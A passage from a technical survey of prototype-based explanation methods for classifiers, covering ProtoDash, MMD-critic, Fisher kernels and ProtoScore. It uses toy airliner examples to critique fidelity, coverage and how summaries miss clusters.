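Three of the researchers behind these methods, including Gurumoorthy, argued against unequal weights in *UniPROT* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret and that uneven emphasis can bias their perception. It adds that prototypes from minority classes tend to receive low weights and so have little influence on the summary. Its method keeps optimal transport but gives every prototype the same weight.

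This requirement makes the problem harder because the score can have increasing returns. Chanda and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of prototypes, k, in advance and assigning each one exactly 1/k of the data. Some of the data can remain unassigned until the set is complete. This *partial* transport score is submodular and has the same best set of k prototypes as the original problem, so greedy search regains its 63% guarantee.

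In the ten-image example with three prototypes, each prototype has to stand for three and a third pictures. A parked airliner almost fits, since there are three of them. The toy plane fits badly, because it would also have to stand for more than two airliners. The method picks A, B and a second A, as MMD-critic did. Equal weights bring back the repetition that ProtoDash was meant to avoid and leave the rarest type out of the summary.

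Chanda and colleagues report that equal weights improved the representation of minority classes on imbalanced image datasets without reducing accuracy on the majority classes. These classes had many members, unlike the toy plane, so the results don't contradict the example. But the experiments were about training classifiers and language models, so the claim that people understand equal weights better still needs to be tested with people.

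### The loan officer's three examples

ProtoDash reached a wider audience through AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit from IBM. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) introduced the toolkit in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, with eight methods for different users. A bank executive might want simple rules that approximate a whole model, and a rejected applicant might want to know what to change. Arya and colleagues suggest ProtoDash for a loan officer who must decide whether to trust the model's recommendation about one customer.

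The toolkit's web demonstration uses real, anonymized applications for home equity credit. An applicant called Robert appears next to three earlier customers, James, Danielle and Franklin, whose scores are 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108. All three defaulted. The loan officer sees that they, like Robert, had a credit inquiry within the past month, and denies his application for now.

The reasoning in this demonstration is weak. According to the demonstration, ProtoDash selects earlier customers whose repayment records match the model's prediction for Robert. If the model predicts a default, the examples will all be people who defaulted, however many similar customers repaid. The loan officer would also need to know how many customers with a recent inquiry repaid their loans. Some of the differences are also large, such as Robert's installment debt burden of 11 compared with James's 89.

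The demonstration labels the scores "similarity to Robert", but they may well be ProtoDash's weights, which measure something different. When the target is a single person, ProtoDash first picks the most similar customer, in this case James. The next picks have to resemble Robert in ways that James doesn't, so a customer almost identical to James would get hardly any weight, despite being very similar to Robert.

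Arya and colleagues also added a score for each feature,

exp(−|xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / σⱼ),

where xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the applicant's and the prototype's values and σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation. It is 1 when the values are equal and about 0.37 when they are one standard deviation apart. They call it feature importance, but it measures only how closely two people match, and a feature can match perfectly without having any effect on the model's prediction.

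*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reviews the toolkit's first two years. By then it had about 26,000 downloads, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects, had accepted it into its incubator. One financial institution's data science team used ProtoDash for the question "Do similar inputs produce the same decision?" ProtoDash suits this question well, but only if it can choose from customers with either outcome, which the web demonstration does not allow. The business gains in the report, such as a 1.3% rise in usable wafers at a chip maker, came from other methods in the toolkit. Later work has reused the loan example. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), for instance, also assigns ProtoDash to the loan officer.

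The toolkit's user guide lists ProtoDash among explanations of a model's individual predictions, while its software groups it with tools that explain datasets. The software's grouping fits the algorithm better, because ProtoDash uses only similarities between examples.

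## Do the examples describe the model or only its data?

Suppose the airport is considering two classifiers. One labels a picture "airplane" when it contains engines, and the other when it contains blue sky. The inspector runs k-medoids on the ten pictures and gets an airliner in flight and a parked airliner. If she used raw pixels and true labels, she gets the same two pictures for both classifiers, because the calculation doesn't use either one. The pictures therefore can't describe how either classifier behaves, including that the second one misses parked airliners and labels gulls as airplanes.

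This reasoning gives a quick test for any selection method: could the selection change if the model were replaced but the data stayed the same? In their original experiments, set cover, the Bayesian Case Model and MMD-critic all fail this test. Two years after MMD-critic was published, its three inventors and a colleague acknowledged in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* that it "has not been extended for explaining a model" (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018).

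Passing the test proves little by itself, because a method could pass by using the model's internal numbers to seed a random draw of pictures. It also matters how the model affects the selection, which is the main difference between the methods below.

### Predicted labels and embeddings

The smallest change is to keep the similarity scores as they were but select from the pictures that the model labels "airplane". For the classifier that relies on blue sky, these might be the six airliners in flight and four gulls. K-medoids with two prototypes would then pick an airliner and a gull, and the inspector would see the problem at once.

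Predicted labels show which pictures the model assigns to a class, but not which ones it treats as alike. Distances between the model's embeddings can show that. In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) measured these distances in a network that recognizes hand movements from a sensor glove. They averaged the embeddings of each class and took the three recordings closest to each average as that class's prototypes.

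Even the model's own embeddings can mislead, because the model still has to turn them into a label. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for sky and one for engines. An airliner in flight is (1, 1), a parked airliner is (0, 1) and a gull is (1, 0), so the parked airliner and the gull are equally far from the airliner in flight. A model whose final step uses only the engine number classifies both airliners as airliners but not the gull, while one that uses only the sky number classifies the gull as an airliner but not the parked airliner. The distances are the same for both models, so only the predicted labels show the difference.

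### Random-forest proximities

In a random forest, each decision tree sorts an example into a final branch, or leaf, using a series of yes-or-no questions. Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, who developed the method's standard software, defined the proximity of two examples as the share of trees that sort them into the same leaf. If two airplanes share a leaf in 70 of 100 trees, their proximity is 0.7. Training determines the questions, so a feature that none of them uses has no effect on proximity.

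*RFX-Fuse* (Kuchar, 2026) quotes Breiman and Cutler's procedure for finding prototypes. For each class, the program finds the example with the most members of that class among its k nearest neighbors by proximity. It then takes the median of each feature over those neighbors. For the next prototype, it repeats the search among examples outside the first group of neighbors.

*Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression* describes these prototypes as very similar to medoids. But a list of medians may not match any real example. A group of patients may include no one with the median age, weight and blood pressure. Kuchar's own formula avoids this by returning the example at the center of the group. Other researchers select medoids directly from the proximities, an approach known as tree-space prototypes.

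The same proximities can identify criticisms. Breiman and Cutler's outlier score divides the class size by the sum of an example's squared proximities to the other members. If the forest's proximities matched the similarities in the ten-image example, an airliner in flight would score 10/5 = 2 and a parked airliner 10/2 = 5. The toy plane would share no leaf with the others, so its score would be infinite. It would also rank first among 5,000 airplanes, where MMD-critic's witness function ranked it last.

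Kuchar adds a measure of which features make the forest treat examples as similar. The program replaces one feature of an example with another example's value and counts how often the example moves to a different leaf. The high-scoring features resemble the subspaces of the Bayesian Case Model, except that they come from the forest rather than from the cluster. But different leaves can give the same label, so a feature can score high without affecting the prediction.

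There is some evidence that forest proximities produce better prototypes than ordinary distances. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) compared nearest-prototype classifiers by their F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. Prototypes based on forest proximities scored higher than those based on straight-line distance in every comparison except one, on handwritten 4s and 9s. On some datasets they also scored higher than the forest itself. That is good for a classifier, but it means the prototypes sometimes disagreed with the model they were supposed to summarize.

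### Fisher kernels

Neural networks have no leaves to compare, but they do have adjustable numbers, called parameters. Khanna and colleagues treat two examples as similar if a small change in the parameters would affect the model's fit to both in the same way. For each example, they compute the gradient of the log-likelihood, a list of numbers that shows how the fit would respond to a change in each parameter. The Fisher kernel compares two such lists, fᵢ and fⱼ:

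κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = fᵢᵀ I⁻¹ fⱼ,

where the matrix I rescales the parameters so that they are comparable.

The method then looks for a few training examples that best represent a set of test examples. For a set S of training examples, the score is

zᵀ K⁻¹ z,

where z lists each chosen example's average similarity to the test examples, and K is the table of similarities among the chosen ones. The program adds the example that raises this score most, and repeats. Apart from a factor of two, this is the score that ProtoGreedy would reach if it allowed negative weights. The main difference from ProtoGreedy is therefore that the kernel comes from the model.

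Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability p, shows what such a kernel emphasizes. Its gradient for an example with features x is (y − p)x, where y is 1 for an airplane and 0 otherwise. If the model gives an airplane a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01x. If it gives the same airplane a probability of 0.6, the gradient is 0.4x, which is 40 times as long. A test picture therefore counts far more toward z when the model is unsure about it than when the model is confidently right, and it counts most when the model is confidently wrong.

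This may not help an inspector who wants to see a typical airplane, but it suits one who wants to know which training pictures contributed to a batch of errors. Two of the three uses that Khanna and colleagues propose are cleaning training data and fixing wrong labels.

They illustrate the kernel with logistic regression and make the puzzling remark that a point exactly on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between two labels, has a similarity of 0 to every other point. But by the formula above, p is 0.5 there and the gradient is half the feature list. The similarities instead approach 0 for points that the model labels correctly and confidently.

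The method also generalizes influence functions, an earlier technique that estimates how one prediction would change if a training example counted slightly more. Influence functions were designed for one prediction at a time, while the Fisher kernel can summarize any number of predictions. The Fisher kernel requires the model's gradients, so the inspector could not use it if the manufacturer let her see only the labels.

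### Ranking pictures by how easily the prediction changes

Stock and Cisse argue that MMD-critic makes only indirect use of a classifier, even when it runs on the classifier's embeddings. Their alternative replaces similarity scores with a test of each picture. A program calculates which tiny change to every pixel would most increase the classifier's error, applies it, and checks whether the classifier still labels the picture correctly, repeating this up to ten times. Pictures that still have the correct label after ten steps can serve as prototypes, and those that lose it after one step as criticisms.

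The number of steps is a rough measure of how far a picture lies from the decision boundary. In a related robustness test, ten such steps reduced a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Only about one in ten of the correctly labeled pictures would have kept their correct labels through enough steps to be prototypes.

For a simple linear classifier, this ranking gives no information beyond the classifier's own confidence. Each step lowers every picture's score by the same amount, so the pictures with the highest scores last longest. Any extra information must come from the curved boundaries of more complex models. Stock and Cisse therefore included selection by confidence as a baseline when they tested the pictures with people.

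The method passes the opening test easily, since a different classifier would keep its labels under different changes. But a picture far from the boundary may be rare. A drawing of an airplane with exaggerated wings might keep its label through all ten steps even if the training data contained only one such drawing. The ranking also has no penalty for repetition, so all the prototypes could be airliners in flight. Because a prototype must keep its correct label, the method would never show a gull that the classifier confidently labels "airplane".

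The criticisms also differ from MMD-critic's, which are pictures that the prototypes represent badly. Stock and Cisse choose pictures that the classifier nearly gets wrong, so a parked airliner could be a criticism in one sense and not in the other. Their ranking can still be useful for an audit, and they used it to look for racial bias in the class "basketball".

### Exemplars for graph networks

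*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses both predicted labels and embeddings in its method for graph neural networks. These networks classify items, such as papers in a citation network, by their features and their links to other items. The paper calls its prototypes exemplars, after a psychological theory that people categorize things by comparing them with remembered examples.

For each item, the program finds the k nearest items in the network's embedding space that have the same predicted label. An item represents every item that has it as one of these k neighbors. The program then greedily picks exemplars that together represent as many items as possible. The number of items represented is a submodular function of the exemplars chosen, so the 63% guarantee for greedy search applies. The program would be very unlikely to pick an isolated item like the toy plane, because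 it is not among any other item's nearest neighbors.

A language model then turns each exemplar into a rule. It receives descriptions of some items that the exemplar represents and some that it doesn't, and writes a short program to tell them apart. It revises the program using cases where the program and the network disagree, then puts the rule into plain language. An item belongs to a class if it satisfies the rule for any of the class's exemplars.

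On eight datasets, the rules matched the network's predictions between 78% and 93% of the time. Three earlier methods never exceeded 56%, and in 14 of 24 cases they produced no usable result. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the earlier ones were designed to classify whole small graphs, such as molecules. A more informative comparison replaced the exemplars with randomly chosen items and kept everything else the same. Fidelity fell noticeably, so the choice of examples does matter, although much of the fidelity comes from the language model's rules.

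Describing the model rather than the data can reveal the model's errors. In a dataset of active and inactive users of a question-and-answer site, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described them as linked to other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues checked the network's predictions and found that it labeled the neighbors inactive too. The rule therefore matched the network's predictions, even though it was wrong about the users, and it helped explain why many of the users that the network labeled inactive were in fact active. A summary based on true labels would have shown the correct pattern and hidden the error.

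The language model could find this error because its descriptions included the neighbors' predicted labels. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that access to the embeddings alone does not reveal in detail how the network arrives at its predictions.

### A representative example may not separate two classes

An image of an airliner in flight may be the most typical image of an airplane and still be a poor guide to how airplanes differ from birds, because gulls also appear against a blue sky. Bista, Mathews and colleagues (2018) encountered the same problem with news in *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*. Suppose articles about climate change deal mainly with the Paris agreement one month and coral bleaching the next, while rising sea levels come up in both. An article on sea levels represents either month well, but it doesn't show what changed between them.

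Their solution is to reward prototypes for resembling their own group and for differing from the others. For each group, the program maximizes

−MMD²(prototypes, own group) + λ MMD²(prototypes, other groups),

where λ sets the importance of the difference. With λ = 0, this is MMD-critic's rule for prototypes.

We can show the effect by adding a class "bird" to the ten-image example, with six gulls against a blue sky and four perched birds. We assume the gulls have a similarity of 1 to the airliners in flight and the perched birds have a similarity of 0 to every airplane. The table shows the scores for a single airplane prototype.

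| Prototype | MMD² to airplanes | MMD² to birds | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in flight (A) | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| Parked airliner (B) | 0.86 | 1.52 | −0.86 | 0.66 |
| Toy plane (C) | 1.26 | 1.52 | −1.26 | 0.26 |

The method selects the airliner in flight if λ is below 0.5 and the parked one if λ is higher. Neither choice is a mistake, because the airliner in flight shows the inspector what most airplanes look like, and the parked one shows her something that no bird in the collection resembles.

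Bista and colleagues tested their approach on thousands of articles about beef bans, gun control and capital punishment. They split each topic's articles into two periods, chose up to 16 prototypes from each period and trained a classifier on the prototypes to predict which period other articles came from. Methods based on MMD differences did best in 20 of 24 comparisons. On handwritten digits, most methods performed about equally well.

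Bista and colleagues also asked crowd workers to assign articles on the beef ban to one of two periods after reading four articles from each. Workers were at least 7% more accurate when the best version of the new method chose the articles they read than when any alternative did. One alternative had the same objective but used a greedy search instead of gradual numerical optimization, so the gain can't come from the contrast between groups alone. Bista and colleagues suggest that the greedy search chose articles too similar to one another.

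The groups in this study were real publication dates, so the prototypes described the news, not a model. An inspector could instead group images by a classifier's predicted labels, to see examples that distinguish the images it labels as airplanes from those it labels as birds. She would still have to guess which difference the classifier relies on.

### The objection that examples leave out the boundary

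Dodge (2022), in *Position*, makes a general case against explaining a model with examples from its training data. He argues that an explanation can draw on the decision boundary, the input and the training data. Examples relate the input to the data but leave out the boundary, which determines the prediction.

Dodge mainly objects that such explanations are unsound, meaning that they imply something false about the system. If a program tells an applicant that she was rejected because similar applicants defaulted, she will assume that it compared her with them. That is true of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each input by looking up similar stored cases, but few people use one. In a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, it was too rare to have its own category. Dodge says that explaining other models as if they worked this way amounts to lying to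 people.

Distance is also an unreliable guide to how similar two examples are. A small change to an input near the decision boundary can flip its label, while a much larger change far from the boundary can leave the label the same. Missing information makes distance even less reliable, since two drivers who look alike in an insurer's records may differ greatly in how much they drink.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on criminal records from Florida to predict who would reoffend. One type of explanation gave the number of people in the training data whose features were identical to the defendant's and the share of them who had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of these people had the outcome that the model predicted for the defendant, so the explanation contradicted the prediction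 it was supposed to support.

The program counted what these people had actually done, not what the model predicted for them. A logistic regression always gives identical inputs the same prediction, so counting predictions would have shown 100% agreement every time. The model's five features allowed only 200 different profiles, but it added up the effects of the features instead of fitting each profile separately. For some profiles, its prediction therefore went against what most people with that profile had done. The 16% measures how often the model departs from its data, and is direct evidence that examples with true labels can misdescribe a model.

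Using predicted labels would remove the contradictions, but the explanation would then only be that the model gave the same answer for everyone with an identical record, and a defendant learns nothing from that.

The objection also applies to summaries of a class. Suppose the inspector sees two airliners and a gull, each with the classifier's label. Countless boundaries would separate the airliners from the gull. Some of them put the toy plane with the airliners and others put it with the gull, so she can't tell from these pictures how the classifier will label it. More pictures would narrow the possibilities but never reduce them to one, even if the pictures were chosen using the model's own embeddings and predictions.

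### Description, and models that decide by prototypes

The objection is strongest against the claim that examples *explain* a decision. Dodge accepts that they describe it and may provide important context. An inspector who asks what the classifier labels "airplane" is asking for a description. If four of the ten pictures with that label are gulls, a summary showing an airliner and a gull answers her question accurately and usefully, even though it doesn't explain why the classifier labeled the gulls that way.

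A prediction that contradicts its examples can also be informative. Dodge and colleagues expected a low share of supporting cases to alert people to defendants near the decision boundary, where predictions were least certain. They found 23 cases, all very close to the boundary, in which changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction.

Some models do decide by comparing inputs with examples, so explaining them with examples is not unsound. Dodge makes this exception for nearest-neighbor classifiers. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that work in a similar way. An encoder turns the input into an embedding, and the network classifies the input by the embedding's distances from a small set of stored prototypes. A decoder turns the prototypes into a form people can view. The prototypes are part of the decision, but what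 a person sees depends on how well the decoder reproduces them.

A summary can also combine prototypes with information about the boundary between classes. Zaidi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 15 pairs among their six hand movements. They edited the prototypes of one movement toward the other and recorded how often the prediction flipped. The flip rates show which classes the model connects, using typical recordings as starting points.

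The pairs of classes that the classifiers separated most accurately tended to be among the hardest to cross with realistic edits. The correlation was −0.37, which could easily arise by chance with only 15 pairs. The results also depended on the editing method, so a map of which classes are hard to cross between partly reflects the method used. Edits that followed the model's gradients could reach almost any class, but only by producing recordings unlike the real data. Edits that borrowed segments from real recordings stayed closer to the data but failed at the hardest boundaries, and in one example they made the finger joints jump in a way no real hand could move.

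### Fidelity is not accuracy

Researchers can address part of this dispute by measuring a nearest-prototype classifier's fidelity, which is how often its predictions match the model's. Many of the experiments described so far reported only the classifier's accuracy, which shows how well the prototypes capture the data.

The prototypes' accuracy and their fidelity to the model can differ considerably. Suppose there are two classes and 100 test pictures, of which the model labels 80 correctly and the prototypes 90. They must disagree on at least ten pictures, because the prototypes are right on ten more. They could disagree on as many as 30 if they make their mistakes on different pictures. Fidelity, the share of pictures on which they agree, is therefore between 70% and 90%, and the accuracy figures alone can't narrow that range.

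High fidelity can also be misleading when the model is good. If the model labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly, a summary that always gives the true label agrees with it 95% of the time without containing any information about the model. It disagrees with the model on all five mistakes. The inspector should check fidelity on those mistakes separately, since that is where the model departs from the data. She should also compare the summary's fidelity with that of randomly chosen prototypes, as Armgaan and colleagues did.

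She could also check whether the summary is stable by running the selection again on the same model. If it returns a different airliner in flight, nothing important has changed, but if the parked airliner disappears, the summary is unreliable. She could then retrain the model from a different random starting point and compare the summaries.

But a stable summary doesn't necessarily describe the model. K-medoids on raw pixels would produce an identical summary for every retrained model because it ignores the model. And if a retrained network gives the same labels but arranges the pictures differently in its internal representation, a summary of that representation should change, while a summary of the labels should stay the same.

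### ProtoScore

Monke and colleagues built ProtoScore, a benchmark that includes both fidelity and stability. It rates a set of prototypes on nine measures, most of them based on distances in the model's latent space (or embedding space). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the total is their plain average.

They demonstrated it on two methods for time series, MAP and MSP, using recordings of normal and abnormal heartbeats. For each method, they trained five models with four prototypes each. The table shows the lowest and highest scores.

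| Measure | What it rewards | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The model gives an example and its prototype the same label (fidelity) | 0.69–0.88 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Consistency | Retrained models have similar prototypes | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Continuity | Slight noise in the input does not change the nearest prototype much | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Contrastivity | The prototypes are far apart | 0.30–0.43 | 0.33–0.49 |
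| Covariate complexity | Prototypes fit their own cluster better than others | 0.65–0.69 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Compactness | There are few prototypes | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | Examples are close to their nearest prototype | 0.60–0.69 | 0.43–0.66 |
| Input completeness | Each cluster has a prototype near its center | 0.57–0.80 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Cohesion of latent space | The clusters are well separated | 0.63–0.66 | 0.39–0.73 |
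| Total | | 0.65–0.68 | 0.56–0.64 |

In four of the five MSP models, the prototypes matched the model's predictions almost perfectly, with a fidelity of at least 0.96, but summarized the data poorly because they represented none of the clusters. MAP's prototypes represented more than half of the clusters but matched the predictions less often. MAP has the better total because only one of the nine measures compares the prototypes with the model's predictions. Someone who wants to know what the model does might reasonably prefer MSP here. On other datasets, MAP often had the higher fidelity too.

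Monke and colleagues warn that a total can hide such weaknesses. The highest total in their tests was 0.76, for MAP on two datasets. They also found that training runs with similar losses, the usual measure of a model's errors, could produce prototypes of different quality, so a model's performance is not enough to predict how good its prototypes will be.

Some of the scores are hard to compare between models. Consistency, for example, is e⁻ᵈ, where d is an average distance in the latent space. An average distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61. If another network arranged everything the same way but with distances twice as large, its score would be 0.37.

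ProtoScore works only for models with a latent space, and the software also requires a decoder. It excludes methods that deliberately place prototypes near the decision boundary, on the grounds that such prototypes don't represent the dataset. It also forms its clusters within the true classes, so input completeness measures coverage of the data rather than of the images the model labels "airplane". The inspector's classifier probably has no decoder, but she can measure fidelity without one. Her prototypes are real pictures, so she can run them through the classifier and compare their labels with the ones it gives the pictures they represent.

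## Do summaries mislead when a class has several clusters?

If a classifier labels all ten airplane pictures correctly, a summary that shows only an airliner in flight may have perfect fidelity and still hide the parked airliners. Many real classes also contain several clusters. In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) trained networks to link each prediction to a training example, then grouped the embeddings with k-means. They found distinct writing styles among handwritten 6s and distinct styles among pictures of dresses.

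The four failures below come from calculations on small, made-up datasets. They show how the methods can mislead, but measuring how often this happens would require experiments on real data.

### A prototype from between two clusters

Suppose a class has four pictures of airliners in flight, four of parked airliners and one of an airliner taking off. We can place them on a line, with the airliners in flight at −1, the parked ones at +1 and the takeoff picture at 0.

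If k-medoids is limited to one prototype, it selects the takeoff picture. That picture is at distance 1 from each of the other eight, for a total of 8. A picture of an airliner in flight has a total of 9, because it is at distance 1 from the takeoff picture and 2 from each of the four parked airliners. The inspector therefore sees no example of an airliner in flight or parked, though these make up eight of the nine pictures in the class.

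Kernel methods can make the same choice. MMD-critic and ProtoDash both start with the example that has the highest average similarity to the data. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarities to all nine pictures add up to

1 + 8a for the takeoff picture, and

4 + a + 4a⁴ for an airliner in flight or a parked one,

where a = exp(−1/2σ²) is the similarity of two pictures at distance 1. The takeoff picture has the larger sum once the bandwidth σ exceeds about 0.79.

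Allowing a second prototype helps if the method can replace its first choice. PAM's SWAP phase replaces the takeoff picture, leaving one airliner in flight and one parked airliner, with a total distance of 1. A purely greedy search, such as MMD-critic's, can't do this. With a bandwidth of 1, MMD-critic keeps the takeoff picture and adds one of the others, for a squared MMD of 0.16. The pair without the takeoff picture would have given 0.004.

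### A small cluster that costs too little to leave out

Now suppose a class has 50 examples at 0, 50 at 2 and five at 10. With two medoids, k-medoids chooses 0 and 2. The five examples at 10 are at distance 8 from the nearest medoid, so the total distance is 40. Moving one medoid to 10 would leave 50 examples at distance 2 from the other medoid, for a total of 100. K-medoids would place a medoid at 10 only if the small cluster had at least 13 members.

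A third medoid goes to the small cluster. MMD-critic selects a prototype from that cluster later, because it is designed to match the clusters' proportions, and one prototype in three would greatly overrepresent a cluster with five of 105 examples. If examples have similarity 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the small cluster gets its first prototype on the seventh pick at the earliest.

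### A low score from a wide kernel

In the ten-image example, the airliners in flight (A) and the parked airliners (B) have a similarity of 0. A wider kernel might give them a similarity of 0.9. If the only prototype is an airliner in flight, the average similarity within the data is then 0.784, and the prototype's average similarity to the data is 0.87. The squared MMD is

0.784 − 2 × 0.87 + 1 = 0.044,

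compared with 0.26 under the original kernel. This is even lower than the 0.06 that the original kernel gave for A and B together. An inspector who compared only the scores would prefer the summary with no parked airliner.

MMD-critic's next pick is still a parked airliner with the wide kernel. But someone who sees 0.044 might decide that the summary is good enough and stop at one picture.

### Criticisms that miss the gap

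Criticisms should reveal a cluster that the prototypes miss, but the rule that Kim and colleagues use can pick the wrong images. With an airliner in flight as the only prototype, the first criticism is another airliner in flight, because the witness function is larger in magnitude there (−0.4) than at the parked airliners (0.3). The inspector sees two pictures of airliners in flight, one presented as typical and the other as an exception.

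The diversity term makes a parked airliner the second criticism. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides about Kim and colleagues' paper, Jitkrittum (2017) asked what happens without this term. Without it, the first five criticisms in this example would all be airliners in flight.

Another fix is to keep the sign of the witness values. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) defines criticisms as the examples with the largest witness values, so only under-represented examples rank highly. This rule picks a parked airliner first. Without a diversity term, it would pick the other two parked airliners next, so it is best to use both signed values and a diversity term.

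Neither fix works well with a wide kernel. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, the witness function is −0.13 at the airliners in flight, −0.06 at the parked ones and 0.1 at the toy plane. The parked airliners now count as slightly over-represented, although they have no prototype. Both rules show the toy plane before any parked airliner.

### Would more prototypes solve the problem?

With three prototypes, k-medoids represents every cluster in the first two failures above, but only because the large clusters have no variation inside them. Suppose each of the two large clusters had 1,000 members, split evenly between two points 0.1 apart. Giving one of them a second medoid would reduce the total distance by 50, while giving the small cluster a medoid would reduce it by only about 40. The third and fourth medoids would therefore go to the large clusters, and the small cluster would not get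 one until the fifth.

Experiments on real pictures suggest that even a large number of prototypes can miss clusters. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, used CIFAR-100, a dataset whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. The group "aquatic mammals", for example, contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. They gave several selection methods only the 20 broad labels and had each choose 100 pictures, five per label. A perfect selection would have included all 100 hidden classes. The table shows averages over three runs.

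| How the method chose pictures within each broad label | Hidden classes shown, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The most typical pictures | 57 |
| At random | 68 |
| k-center, which tries to leave no picture far from a chosen one | 73 |
| Facility location, the similarity version of k-medoids | 83 |

Choosing the most typical pictures did worse than choosing at random. That method scored each picture separately, so it could take several near-duplicates from the same dense region. Facility location did much better because a picture similar to one already chosen adds little to its score. It still missed 17 hidden classes, although it had enough picks to cover all of them.

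When Bai and Zhi removed the labels, the most typical pictures again covered fewer classes than a random draw on all three datasets they tried. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the typical pictures covered 37 kinds, random pictures covered 61, and pictures chosen by facility location covered 79. The differences were largest when the number of pictures chosen equaled the number of classes, and smaller with four times as many.

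These results are stronger evidence than the calculations, since the pictures are real and the methods weren't given the hidden classes. But the hidden classes are categories that people named, and some may not form separate clusters in the embedding. Bai and Zhi also wanted to choose training data, so they didn't study what a person would learn from the pictures.

### Clustering first

Another approach is to find the clusters first and reserve at least one prototype for each. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) sorted samples of code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, into 100 clusters. It reserved one pick for each and divided the remaining picks among them proportionally. When each method selected 20% of the data, this one covered every cluster, while three others covered 88%, 78% and 72% of them.

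The 100% follows from the rule, because the method takes one sample from each cluster and the measure counts how many clusters are sampled. It isn't evidence that the clusters are the right ones. The other figures are more informative because they show how many clusters a method can miss even when it keeps a fifth of the data.

Clustering first can also replace one failure with another. If k-means divides the class with 50 examples at 0, 50 at 2 and five at 10 into two clusters, it puts the five distant examples in their own cluster and merges the two large groups, because it squares the distances. With one prototype per cluster, the inspector then sees the small group and only one of the large ones. Using three clusters avoids this, but she would have to know that there are three groups.

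### Coverage radii, and the outliers they attract

In set cover, a prototype covers only the examples within its radius. A radius of 0.5 works well in the takeoff example, because the takeoff picture covers only itself, while an airliner in flight and a parked airliner cover four pictures each. With a radius of 1.5, the takeoff picture covers all nine, and a single prototype seems to be enough. The radius therefore has to be smaller than the gap between clusters, as does a kernel's bandwidth.

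Biologists have tested similar ideas on cells. Their experiments can measure gene activity in millions of cells, and "sketching" methods select a smaller set for further analysis. *Sphetcher* selects representative cells within spheres and is sensitive to rare cell types. Other methods repeatedly add the cell farthest from those already chosen.

Methods that aim for coverage can select too many odd cells. *Distribution-based Sketching of Single-Cell Samples* (Baskaran, Ranek and colleagues, 2022) compared two of them with kernel herding, a greedy MMD method much like the prototype step of MMD-critic. The coverage methods concentrated on sparse regions and largely ignored dense ones. Kernel herding preserved the clusters' shares of the data better than either coverage method or random sampling. But the selections contained 200 to 2,500 cells, enough to give a small cluster its share. Three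 or four pictures are too few for that, as the seventh pick in the second failure shows.

Corrupted data make the problem worse. Bai and Zhi added corrupted examples to CIFAR-100, so that 30% of the collection was outliers with random labels. When the methods chose 100 examples without using labels, 99% of k-center's picks and 97% of facility location's were corrupted. The outliers were far from everything else, so the methods picked them to cover regions that their other picks didn't. Facility location had done best on clean data, but that advantage may not carry over to data with many outliers.

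To fix this, Bai and Zhi keep the more typical half of the data and then look for coverage within it. This removed every corrupted example from the selection. In the ten-image example, though, the more typical half consists of five airliners in flight, so the filter would remove all the parked ones. Similarly, in the Verilog experiment, a method that first filtered its data for quality lost every member of 12 small clusters.

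A better filter would distinguish a small cluster from isolated errors. In *SKIM*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct each cell's gene activity and recorded its error on each cell throughout training. They expected this error to change steadily for rare but genuine cells and erratically for abnormal ones. Their method removes the cells with erratic errors, clusters the rest, and samples from the clusters, taking their size into account.

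On one dataset, a classifier trained on 4% of the cells was as accurate (82%) as one trained on all of them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same signal separates a parked airliner from a mislabeled picture.

### Weights and counts

A missing cluster can show up in ProtoDash's weights as a sum below 1, as it did with the toy plane. In the second failure, the weights add up to 0.952 if the clusters are unrelated under the kernel, and the remaining 0.048 is exactly the small cluster's share.

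Weights are less helpful when the kernel is wide or a cluster is still missing. With a similarity of 0.9 between A and B, an airliner in flight has a weight of 0.87 as the only prototype, although airliners in flight make up only 60% of the pictures. In the takeoff example, with a bandwidth of 1, the takeoff picture has a weight of 0.65 as the only prototype, 0.48 with two prototypes, and 0.11, its true share, with three. The weight becomes accurate only once every cluster has a prototype, when the inspector needs it less.

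If every example counts toward its nearest prototype, the number of examples each prototype stands for hides poor fits, as SPOT's weights do, even though counting seems simpler. The takeoff picture would stand for all nine pictures, and the counts in the second failure would be 50 and 55.

It is better to count only the examples that closely resemble a prototype. The takeoff picture then stands for one picture out of nine. In the second failure, the two prototypes each stand for 50 examples, and five examples closely resemble neither. This count reveals both failures, as long as "closely" means a distance smaller than the gap between clusters.

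### Choosing the bandwidth

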